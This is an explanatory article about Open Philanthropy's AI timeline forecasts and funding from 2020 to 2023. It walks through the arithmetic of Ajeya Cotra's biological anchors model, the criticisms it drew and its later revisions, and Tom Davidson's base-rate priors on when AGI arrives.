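# Open Philanthropy's AI forecasts and the timing of its AI funding, 2020–2023

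## The funder, its early bet on AI and its research programme

Open Philanthropy is the former name of an American grantmaking organisation that advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, on giving away their fortune. It began working on the risks of advanced AI in 2015, when few other philanthropists were doing so. Between 2020 and 2023, its staff published a series of long reports that tried to estimate when such AI might arrive, how dangerous it might be and how quickly it might take over human work. Over the same years, the organisation's spending on AI risk rose and then stalled, and it then began to reconsider that spending.

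It is unlikely that the forecasts simply drove the funding. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority four years before the first of these reports came out, and it wanted the reports largely to check beliefs that its leaders already held.

### Whose money it was

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz set up in 2011. According to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, the partnership started in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began operating independently in 2017. It became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion.

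Open Philanthropy, though usually called a foundation, does not own the money it directs. According to its *Governance*, its staff investigate and recommend grants, and other bodies award them, most commonly the Good Ventures Foundation. Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history the organisation had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Tuna chairs the boards of both organisations, and Moskovitz sits on both. An analyst's forecast could therefore change funding only if grantmakers acted on it, the leadership agreed, and the two donors were willing to pay.

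Karnofsky led the organisation until 2021, when Alexander Berger, another co-founder, joined him as co-chief executive. Karnofsky, in *Open Philanthropy’s New Co-CEO*, described how they divided the work. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, under the heading Global Health and Wellbeing. Karnofsky kept the *longtermist* portfolio, meaning grants that aim to improve the very long-run future: work on AI risk, work on biosecurity and pandemics, and efforts to recruit more people to such problems, many of them from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. (The portfolio took the name Global Catastrophic Risks during 2023, and the split of money between the two halves later became a question in its own right.)

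Berger's side could judge a grant by how many years of healthy life it added, while Karnofsky's side judged grants by how much they raised the odds of a good long-term future. Karnofsky admitted that some key premises of this work "likely won't become very clear for decades or more". His side therefore couldn't wait for results to correct its decisions and had to rely on beliefs about the future. For AI, the most obvious of these was a belief about when advanced AI would arrive.

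Karnofsky took leave in 2023 to work on AI safety, and that July he gave up his post as co-chief executive to become Director of AI Strategy (Karnofsky 2023, *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*). He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

### The 2016 case for AI

Open Philanthropy's first look at the subject was a brief cause report in 2015. The commitment came the next year, in two posts by Karnofsky. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed test, which an AI system can pass in any of these ways:

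- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world, or more than half of total wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The definition is looser than "artificial general intelligence", the usual term for a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system that was superb at running experiments and poor at nearly everything else could still count. Looser definitions make for earlier dates, which is worth remembering whenever someone compares one forecast with another. (A forecast of this kind goes by the name *timeline*: a probability distribution over the date of arrival. "Short timelines" means that much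 of the probability falls soon.)

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036) at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would find a chance of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would find a chance of at least 1%.

Surveys of AI researchers played a small part in the 10% figure. In the survey he thought most useful, from 2014, the median date respondents gave for a 10% chance of machines that can do most human jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He distrusted all such surveys because the respondents seemed to be answering without much thought. He also put little weight on estimates of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a brain, since processing power is only a limited guide to what a machine can do.

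The forecast relied mostly on long conversations with three technical advisors who were also friends: Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Together with three other early-career researchers, they listed "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do and that AI researchers had not yet reproduced. The list didn't look especially long, nothing on it clearly required decades of trial and error, and several items might share a solution. The group's pooled guesses implied a probability of 10% or more within 20 years.

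This is weak evidence for a decision of that size, as Karnofsky acknowledged. The advisors were junior and not a representative sample, and because nobody had documented the conversations, he didn't expect to convince outsiders. In his favour, he named findings that would have lowered the figure, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems. He also compared it with developments he thought less likely, giving at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within the same 20 years. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the number had "felt very bold at the time" and counted it among early views that now seemed accurate or even conservative. That's fair, though events could do little to refute a forecast of only "at least 10%".

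Karnofsky wrote that without his belief in a short timeline, AI risk "would probably still be a focus area", but not one to prioritise so highly. The companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the point and gave the rest of his case: the stakes were enormous, few others were funding the work, and there was useful work to do. The timeline mattered to the first and last of these. Philanthropy often takes decades to build up a field, so a danger 20 years off already counts as urgent. A short timeline also weakened an objection he had once taken seriously, that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that today's technical research would be useless. He also dropped the objection because he had come to see plenty of technical work worth doing however long transformative AI took.

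Karnofsky also described the bet as mainly one of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He saw few grants ready to make and warned that Open Philanthropy might not recommend large amounts in the area for a long time (a large grant to OpenAI followed in 2017). At the start, then, a shortage of people and projects limited spending, and a more confident forecast would not have produced more of either.

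### Checking beliefs already held

By the end of 2018, Open Philanthropy was giving well over $100 million a year. It had decided to hold funds in reserve instead of expanding its budgets until it was more confident in its choice of causes. It thought it reasonably likely that more than half of all available capital would eventually go to longtermist work. The maximally thorough investigation that Karnofsky had imagined in 2016 did not yet exist.

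In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a new function, tentatively named "worldview investigations". Its staff would identify debatable views of Open Philanthropy's that strongly influenced its choice of causes, examine the arguments for and against them, and write these up so that outsiders could criticise them. His one example was the view that there was a nontrivial likelihood of transformative AI by 2036. Nick Beckstead led the work at first. Karnofsky said he would consider it a major benefit if the work changed Open Philanthropy's mind or the minds of people who disagreed.

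The research set out to test an existing conviction. That is a good reason to do research, but it is a different task from telling a grantmaker how much to spend next year, and the plan contained no rule for turning a predicted date into a budget. Karnofsky had broader decisions in mind. A year later he called the investigations crucial for dividing capital between longtermist and other giving, and for ranking causes within the longtermist share.

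The work went slowly. Open Philanthropy had originally hoped to have fairly thorough write-ups of one or two key beliefs by 2020, public or not, and a plan for scaling up the team. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky reported that the work had been "significantly more challenging than expected", even though they had expected it to be challenging. The questions spanned several academic fields and did not fit the methods of any of them. Analysts had to get up to speed on several literatures without becoming expert in any, spend a lot of time collecting comments from experts, and keep deciding whether a sub-question deserved months or an afternoon.

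The publication list in Open Philanthropy's *Research & Updates* has many entries under AI risk for individual scientists between September 2019 and June 2020. Most are neuroscientists, with a few physicists and computer scientists. These entries give some idea of how much work the research took. The report on the computing power of the human brain followed in September 2020.

Few people could do this work or wanted to. Open Philanthropy spent most of 2018 on a recruitment drive that brought in five full-time research staff, and found it so hard that it didn't plan to repeat it on that scale. In 2019 it added one person, Tom Davidson, to the worldview team, and Karnofsky still called the team's work "a very hard area to hire for".

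The other response was to narrow the programme. The team had started work on several questions about AI risk. As its estimates of how long each would take grew, it dropped every question except whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. Three drafts on that question were well advanced by the 2019 review.

This choice put the timing of advanced AI first, its dangers second and the response to them third. Karnofsky did not list a fuller assessment of the risks and of what they meant for "today's priorities" as current work until *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, after the first timelines reports were out. The question of priorities bears most directly on a funder's spending decisions. By then, the same small team was also revising figures for the other side of the organisation, such as the economic value of a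 year of healthy life.

Joseph Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Davidson, who wrote the main reports, were on Open Philanthropy's staff, although accounts often describe the reports as "commissioned". The 2018 plan allowed for reports by contractors or grantees, but outsiders contributed to these as interviewees and reviewers. As employees, the three writers knew which beliefs the organisation's choices depended on, but they were also testing the premises of their own employer's strategy. From 2021 the same executive, Karnofsky, oversaw both their AI research and the AI grants. The reports were not official doctrine. When Open Philanthropy compiled its staff's key writings on AI in October 2024, it added that it had no "institutional view" and that its programme staff often disagreed.

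Karnofsky's forecast changed little after the first round of research. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2021, he still put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. This was a slightly stronger claim than the one he made in 2016, because five fewer years remained, and it now came with several hundred pages of argument that other people could check.

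The table lists the main reports. It also includes David Roodman's study of economic growth, which Open Philanthropy published in the same period, and Cotra's later revision of her forecast.

| Published | Author | Report | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | David Roodman | *Modeling the Human Trajectory* | What does the long record of economic growth imply about future growth? |
| September 2020 | Joseph Carlsmith | *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* | How much computing would a machine need to do what a brain does? |
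| 2020 (draft) | Ajeya Cotra | *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* | When will someone be able to afford to train transformative AI? |
| 2021 | Tom Davidson | *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* | What would the history of other technologies lead one to expect of AI? |
| 2021 (shorter version 2023) | Joseph Carlsmith | *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | How likely is AI to take power from people, with catastrophic results? |
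| Mid-2021 | Tom Davidson | *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* | Could AI make the economy grow about ten times faster this century? |
| 2022 | Ajeya Cotra | Update to the biological anchors forecast | How had her forecast changed in two years? |
| 2023 | Tom Davidson | *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* | How long from AI doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them? |

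## The biological anchors report on when transformative AI arrives

Karnofsky's 2016 forecast came from private conversations that outsiders could not check. Ajeya Cotra's draft, which she posted on the discussion site LessWrong in September 2020, instead used a spreadsheet calculation that anyone could open and alter. She also asked a narrower question than he had, about the year in which an AI project could afford the computation to train a single model that transforms the world. In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked readers not to circulate the graphs, because her numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent an Open Philanthropy view.

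Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, until it performs well. Engineers measure the computation required in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and projected that this requirement would fall as researchers found better algorithms. She also projected how many FLOP someone would be willing to buy for one training run, which would rise as each dollar bought more FLOP and spending grew. The forecast date is the year when that amount reaches the requirement. She quantified Karnofsky's loose definition of "transformative" as economic growth about ten times faster, or roughly 30% a year instead of 3%.

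Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the main reasons for forecasting the date from computation in *Grokking Bioanchors*, its walk-through of the draft. Researchers had proposed many of the successful algorithms decades earlier, but these only became competitive once computers were fast enough. Computation is also easy to count, unlike ideas.

### What a brain computes

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so the amount of computation needed to train one was unknown. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into making it. Her starting figure came from Joseph Carlsmith's report on the brain, which Open Philanthropy published the same month.

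Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what a brain does, given the right software. His main method counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the total is around 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He compared this with other approaches, such as scaling up from computer models of the retina and calculating an upper limit from the brain's energy use. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and he saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

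Cotra used 10¹⁵ as her central figure for the brain. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because the network designs of 2020 were probably cruder than the brain's. This second figure is the computation needed to run the model for one *subjective second*, the time it takes the model to process as much as a person does in a second, which is three or four words for a language model.

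### From running a model to training one

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the cost of training as a product:

training FLOP = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the number of FLOP per subjective second. K × Pᵅ is the number of separate pieces of experience the model has to learn from, which grows with its number of parameters, P. Cotra estimated K and α from theory and from the behaviour of existing networks, and used 1,700 and 0.8 in one worked example. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds in each piece of experience. Roughly, it is how long one must watch the model to tell whether a small change made it better or worse. The effect is clear at once when a network is learning to predict the next word, but might take years to show when it is learning to run a company.

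Her example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumed a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price. She thought that cost was a good enough explanation of why nobody had built such a model, since it wouldn't be worth the money.

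For a transformative model, she put P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. She had no comparable way to estimate H, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty. Her range for H ran from one second to 32 years, a factor of a billion, and all of that uncertainty carries over to the answer.

The case for long horizons starts with the inefficiency of machine learning. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading but was still much less useful than a person at nearly every job involving language. A transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that anyone could write such a learning method by hand, so it would have to come from training. Natural selection produced the human method over generations that each lasted months or years, so training might need pieces of experience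 of similar length.

She also listed ways around this. People can reward a behaviour immediately because they know it will be useful later, as adults do with children's homework. Long reasoning consists of short steps, which a model could learn one at a time. Skills that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training.

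She therefore split the idea into three *anchors*, her word for the biological quantities she worked from. The short-horizon version covers horizons from 1 second to about 17 minutes, the medium version from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long version from 12 days to about 32 years.

Multiplying her central values for the short version gives about 2 × 10³² FLOP, but the median she reported, from full probability distributions, was about 10³¹. Epoch AI gives 10³² for the same anchor. Differences of this size are normal in the draft, and the worked example below shows that they matter less than one might expect.

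### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The other three anchors use biology more directly. For the *lifetime* anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion seconds (32 years) that a person takes to reach peak productivity, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied that by 1,000, partly because existing models needed hundreds or thousands of human lifetimes of experience to master a single game.

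The *genome* anchor keeps the long horizons and still assumes a model that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, but it cuts the number of parameters to about 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than finished brains. Cotra was sceptical because, if the idea were right, a mouse-sized model that learned new games would have cost only a few million dollars, and nobody had built one.

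For the *evolution* anchor, she added up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. She assumed that the average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

She then took into account that no transformative model existed yet. The largest training run of 2019 had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about a million dollars. If slightly more computation were enough, some rich company would presumably have tried it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor, moving its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸, and about 10% from the short-horizon anchor.

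| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Need halves every | Most that algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | factor of 100 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | factor of 100 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | factor of 1,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | factor of 1,000 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | factor of 10,000 |
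| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | factor of 100,000 |
| More than any of these | – | 10% | – | – |

The weights are judgment calls, and Cotra presented them that way. She started with the hypotheses that require the most compute. She thought it about 90% likely that the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would suffice, and about 80% likely for the long-horizon anchor. She then divided the remaining probability among the other hypotheses according to how plausible each seemed. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

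### The year when supply meets need

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI. They had retrained image-recognition networks from different years until each one matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three and a half years, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative task that nobody has yet achieved.

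Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought about a million times more of it. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly to $1 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a share she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

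With these inputs, the short-horizon anchor works out as follows.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest run | Supply (FLOP) | Need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10³⁰ |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 3.1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2036 | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | $45 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |

In 2025 the need is nearly 8,000 times the supply, a gap of about 13 doublings. Cheaper chips narrow the gap by 0.4 doublings a year, larger budgets by 0.5, and better algorithms by a third of a doubling. At the combined rate of 1.23 doublings a year, supply meets need about ten and a half years later, in the second half of 2035. If the original need were 10³² instead of 10³¹, this would happen only about three years later. In this kind of calculation, an error in the growth rates can easily change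 the result more than an error in the starting point.

The same arithmetic puts the medium-horizon median at about 2044 and the long-horizon median in the early 2060s. Even the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP becomes affordable late in the century, after algorithms have improved by the maximum Cotra allowed. These dates come from medians and straight trend lines, whereas Cotra spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude and then combined the anchors by weight. Epoch AI reports the combined result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

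Cotra thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI at early dates, since regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could cause delays. She thought it probably underestimated the chance at late dates, since researchers might by then have found a route other than training a giant network. The calculation also leaves out any help that AI might give to AI research itself.

### Is the brain any guide at all?

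The best-known criticism of the report came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book projected strong AI for about 2010, and a later one is with Open Philanthropy.

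His central point is that the computation an AI needs depends on what its builders know, so the amount a brain or evolution used is no guide to it. He argued that if researchers find better methods than the present ones, AI will arrive before the model's date. If they don't know how to build it, the computation required could far exceed anything in biology, so the model isn't a safe upper limit either. He also thought the track record of such estimates counted against them. In a passage reproduced in Alexander's essay on the dispute, he predicts that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate putting AI 30 years away.

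Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. He called the method the biggest input to his thinking about timelines that did not rest on trusting other people. In his post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses people had pointed out but still found the method useful. On his reading, training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so the date at which it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI arrives.

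This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that transformative AI must be centuries away. It gives weaker support for the 2050 estimate. Cotra used the model's median as her own, which is odd because the model gives an upper limit. If the true date was likely to be earlier than the model's, her best guess should have been earlier too.

Yudkowsky's appeal to history has held up less well. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted in about 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Both dates look better today than Cotra's. Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm to overtake the trend, but faster progress within the existing paradigm shortened the forecasts.

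Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, set out both sides of the dispute at length in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* (2022) and took a position between them. He accepted that human inventions usually perform within a few orders of magnitude of their natural counterparts and that computation drives AI progress fairly reliably. Given both, he thought the draft, which ran to more than 200 pages, should move a reader's views by some amount greater than zero. That modest conclusion is about right, because the calculation's most important input ranged over a factor of a billion.

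Another critic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, objected that all the biology was decoration for a single assumption, that computers would keep getting cheaper. If they do, any computation eventually becomes affordable, even a rerun of evolution. The arithmetic above partly supports him, since it makes the evolution anchor affordable before 2100. Alexander answered that the model was still useful for estimating when things become affordable. Another of nostalgebraist's complaints, made almost in passing, turned out to be more important. He pointed out that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper about image classifiers and that she admitted spending less time on it than on any other part.

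### Kokotajlo's median of 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and led the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, liked the model but disagreed with the numbers. He recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030.

In the worked example, two changes to the assumptions about algorithms are enough to move the crossing from late 2035 to 2030. The computation needed halves every year instead of every three years, and there is no limit on how far algorithms can improve. The anchor, chips and budgets stay the same.

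A review beneath *Draft report on AI timelines*, apparently by Kokotajlo, called the draft the best thing anyone had written on the subject. It compared the framework to a climate model, where the alternatives are extending a line on a graph or polling people with vaguely relevant credentials. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a higher training compute requirement and a slower rate of improvement, and still get a date. The reviewer thought the requirement should be substantially lower than Cotra's and worried that it might fall faster than she projected.

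When Kokotajlo later described his re-run, a critic asked what use a model was if it gave 2030 or 2050 depending on who ran it. The critic argued that people must start with an intuition and then choose inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that in his case playing with the model had shifted his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Another participant brought up the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several quantities. Nobody has found a mistake in the equation, but Drake's own inputs gave anything from a thousand to a hundred million civilisations.

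Both sides have a point. The framework gave people specific quantities to argue about, and researchers could measure two of them, the price of chips and the efficiency of algorithms. But the median forecast depended on the inputs each user chose. In 2020, at least one careful user of the same spreadsheet would have given a funder a deadline twenty years earlier than Cotra's.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

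Two years after the draft, Cotra moved her own median forward by ten years. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave these probabilities:

| By | Probability of transformative AI |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% |
| 2036 | 35% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2050 | 60% |

In 2020 she had given 15% to 2036, so that figure more than doubled.

One of her reasons was that she was now using a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Some of the ten-year shift from 2050 to 2040 therefore came from forecasting an easier achievement rather than from new information about AI.

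Another was that training on short horizons looked more promising. In the 2020 model's terms, this shifts weight from the medium and long anchors towards the short one, whose median crossing is about eight years earlier than the medium anchor's. She also cited faster progress than she had expected.

Some of the evidence pointed to a later date. In the comments on the update, one reader argued that governments would probably try to regulate AI, which could delay it. Another raised DeepMind's 2022 work on its Chinchilla model, which had found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 implied slower growth. At Chinchilla's rough ratio of 20 words or word fragments per parameter, a network of the size she imagined would need about nine times more data than her formula gives. By the arithmetic of the worked example, that would push the forecast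 back two or three years.

Cotra kept revising her forecast. In a published discussion with Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI able to do 99% of the jobs people can do remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years and Erdil's was 40.

### Which inputs were wrong

By 2026, people had five years of data to compare with the draft. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, used a report card that John Crox had published in 2025 on Tom Davidson's later model, which shares most of Cotra's inputs. Crox took his measurements from Epoch AI. (Alexander is not a neutral judge of timelines, having worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*.)

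*Effective compute* in the table means physical computation adjusted for better algorithms, so that a method twice as efficient counts as twice the computation.

| Input | What Cotra assumed | What Alexander reports |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | improves about 1.3-fold a year | improved 3.0-fold a year |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | fairly close |
| Price of computation | halves every 2.5 years | fairly close |
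| Length of training runs | left out | one of the sources of growth |
| Effective compute overall | grows 3.6-fold a year | grew 10.7-fold a year |

The difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds, so it matters even though the anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Growing from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one, which moves the date from 2041 to 2031. Cotra assumed even slower growth after 2025 because she expected the surge in spending to ease off. Her assumptions in the worked example multiply to about 2.4-fold a year. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

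Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time means that efficiency improves about 1.7-fold a year, but Cotra deliberately lowered this to about 1.3-fold. Keeping their rate would have closed about a third of the gap between hers and the true rate. The rest of the gap came from the choice of evidence. Hernandez and Brown measured progress at matching a 2012 image classifier, which was an easy task by 2019. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple gains. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to change her assumptions.

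Cotra's forecast of spending deserves more credit than it usually gets. A billion-dollar training run seemed extravagant in 2020, and it still did in 2022 to "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures with those superforecasters gave in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, with spending then doubling only about every eight years. Anyone who had used their inputs instead of Cotra's would have been much less accurate.

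The weights on the anchors are harder to judge. Alexander argues that they made little difference, because the high and low anchors cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same forecast. He also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, citing METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take humans. By early 2026, the best systems could complete tasks that take humans close to a full day, well beyond a few seconds, and they still weren't transformative.

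But METR measures the length of the tasks that a finished system can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the experience it learns from. Companies trained these systems largely by having them predict the next word, which is about the shortest horizon possible. If the systems can now do a day's work, that looks more like evidence for the short-horizon anchor than against it, since that anchor rests on the idea that skills learned over short stretches might carry over to long ones. Later training on longer tasks makes this somewhat less clear. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute would reach that anchor's median of 10³¹ in about 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong. There is more reason to doubt the lifetime anchor, because by the same reckoning the industry passed its median of 10²⁸ in about 2025, and the world economy is not growing at 30% a year.

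A deeper problem went unnoticed for more than five years. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander (2026) relayed a point from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, about Cotra's estimate of how much worse 2020 technology was than the brain. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Hardly any of them involved the state of machine learning in 2020, and they would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet the model needs a figure specific to 2020, because it subtracts algorithmic progress starting from that year. If Cotra had made the same estimate in 2000 and then allowed for 20 years of better algorithms, her requirement for 2020 would have been much lower. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this.

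Cotra could have guarded against some of this by being less certain about the trends. She gave each anchor a wide distribution but entered the growth rates as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed this out in 2022 and concluded that the model was overconfident. His modified version had a median of 2036. The 2020 forecast would have given much more probability to early dates if it had used a range of plausible rates for algorithmic progress, including the 16-month figure in Cotra's own main source. It put less than a 10% chance on transformative AI before 2030.

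## Forecasts from base rates and economic history

Cotra's forecast depended on a detailed account of how machine learning works, and most of her critics attacked that account. Open Philanthropy also published three reports that used almost none of that detail. In one, Tom Davidson asked how long ambitious research projects usually take. In another, his colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to twelve thousand years of economic output. In his second report, Davidson asked whether economics gives any reason to rule out the very fast growth that Cotra had used to define transformative AI.

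### Each year of research as a trial

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually taken as the start of AI research. Once a year, this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and whether it has produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), which by Davidson's definition must also cost no more than human workers. They learn nothing about what existing AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036.

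A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treats each year of research as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI, and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 years without success, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected these estimates because the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure becomes 99%.

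He kept the structure of the rule and changed its starting point. Someone who gives the first trial a 1/N chance of success should, after n failures, give the next trial a chance of

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v, the number of "virtual successes", determines how quickly failures reduce the initial estimate of the chance of success. With Davidson's preferred value, v = 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N means an even chance that success takes N years or more.

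If N = 300, the chance of success in the year after 64 failures is 1/364, so the chance of another failure is 363/364. The chance of failure in the following year is 364/365, and so on. The product of 16 of these fractions cancels to 363/379, which leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. With N = 100, the product is 163/179 and the chance is 8.9%.

The same arithmetic shows how much the 64 years of failure matter:

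| First-trial probability | Chance of success within 16 years, before any failures | The same chance after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A long run of failure sharply lowers a wildly optimistic forecast but barely changes a sceptical one. Davidson argued that researchers' failure to build AGI since the 1950s, which people often cite as a reason it can't be close, isn't enough on its own to push the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. Anyone who goes lower must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

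So nearly everything depends on the first-trial probability, and the evidence for that is thin. Davidson compared AGI with several classes of things that seemed relevantly similar:

- He listed 11 successes of scientific and engineering fields that were trying to build something ambitious. Their median completion time was 75 years. Allowing for the fact that he had picked successes, he drew a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
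- Developments that transformed work and society have been so rare (he counted two) that the chance should be below 1/130 a year.
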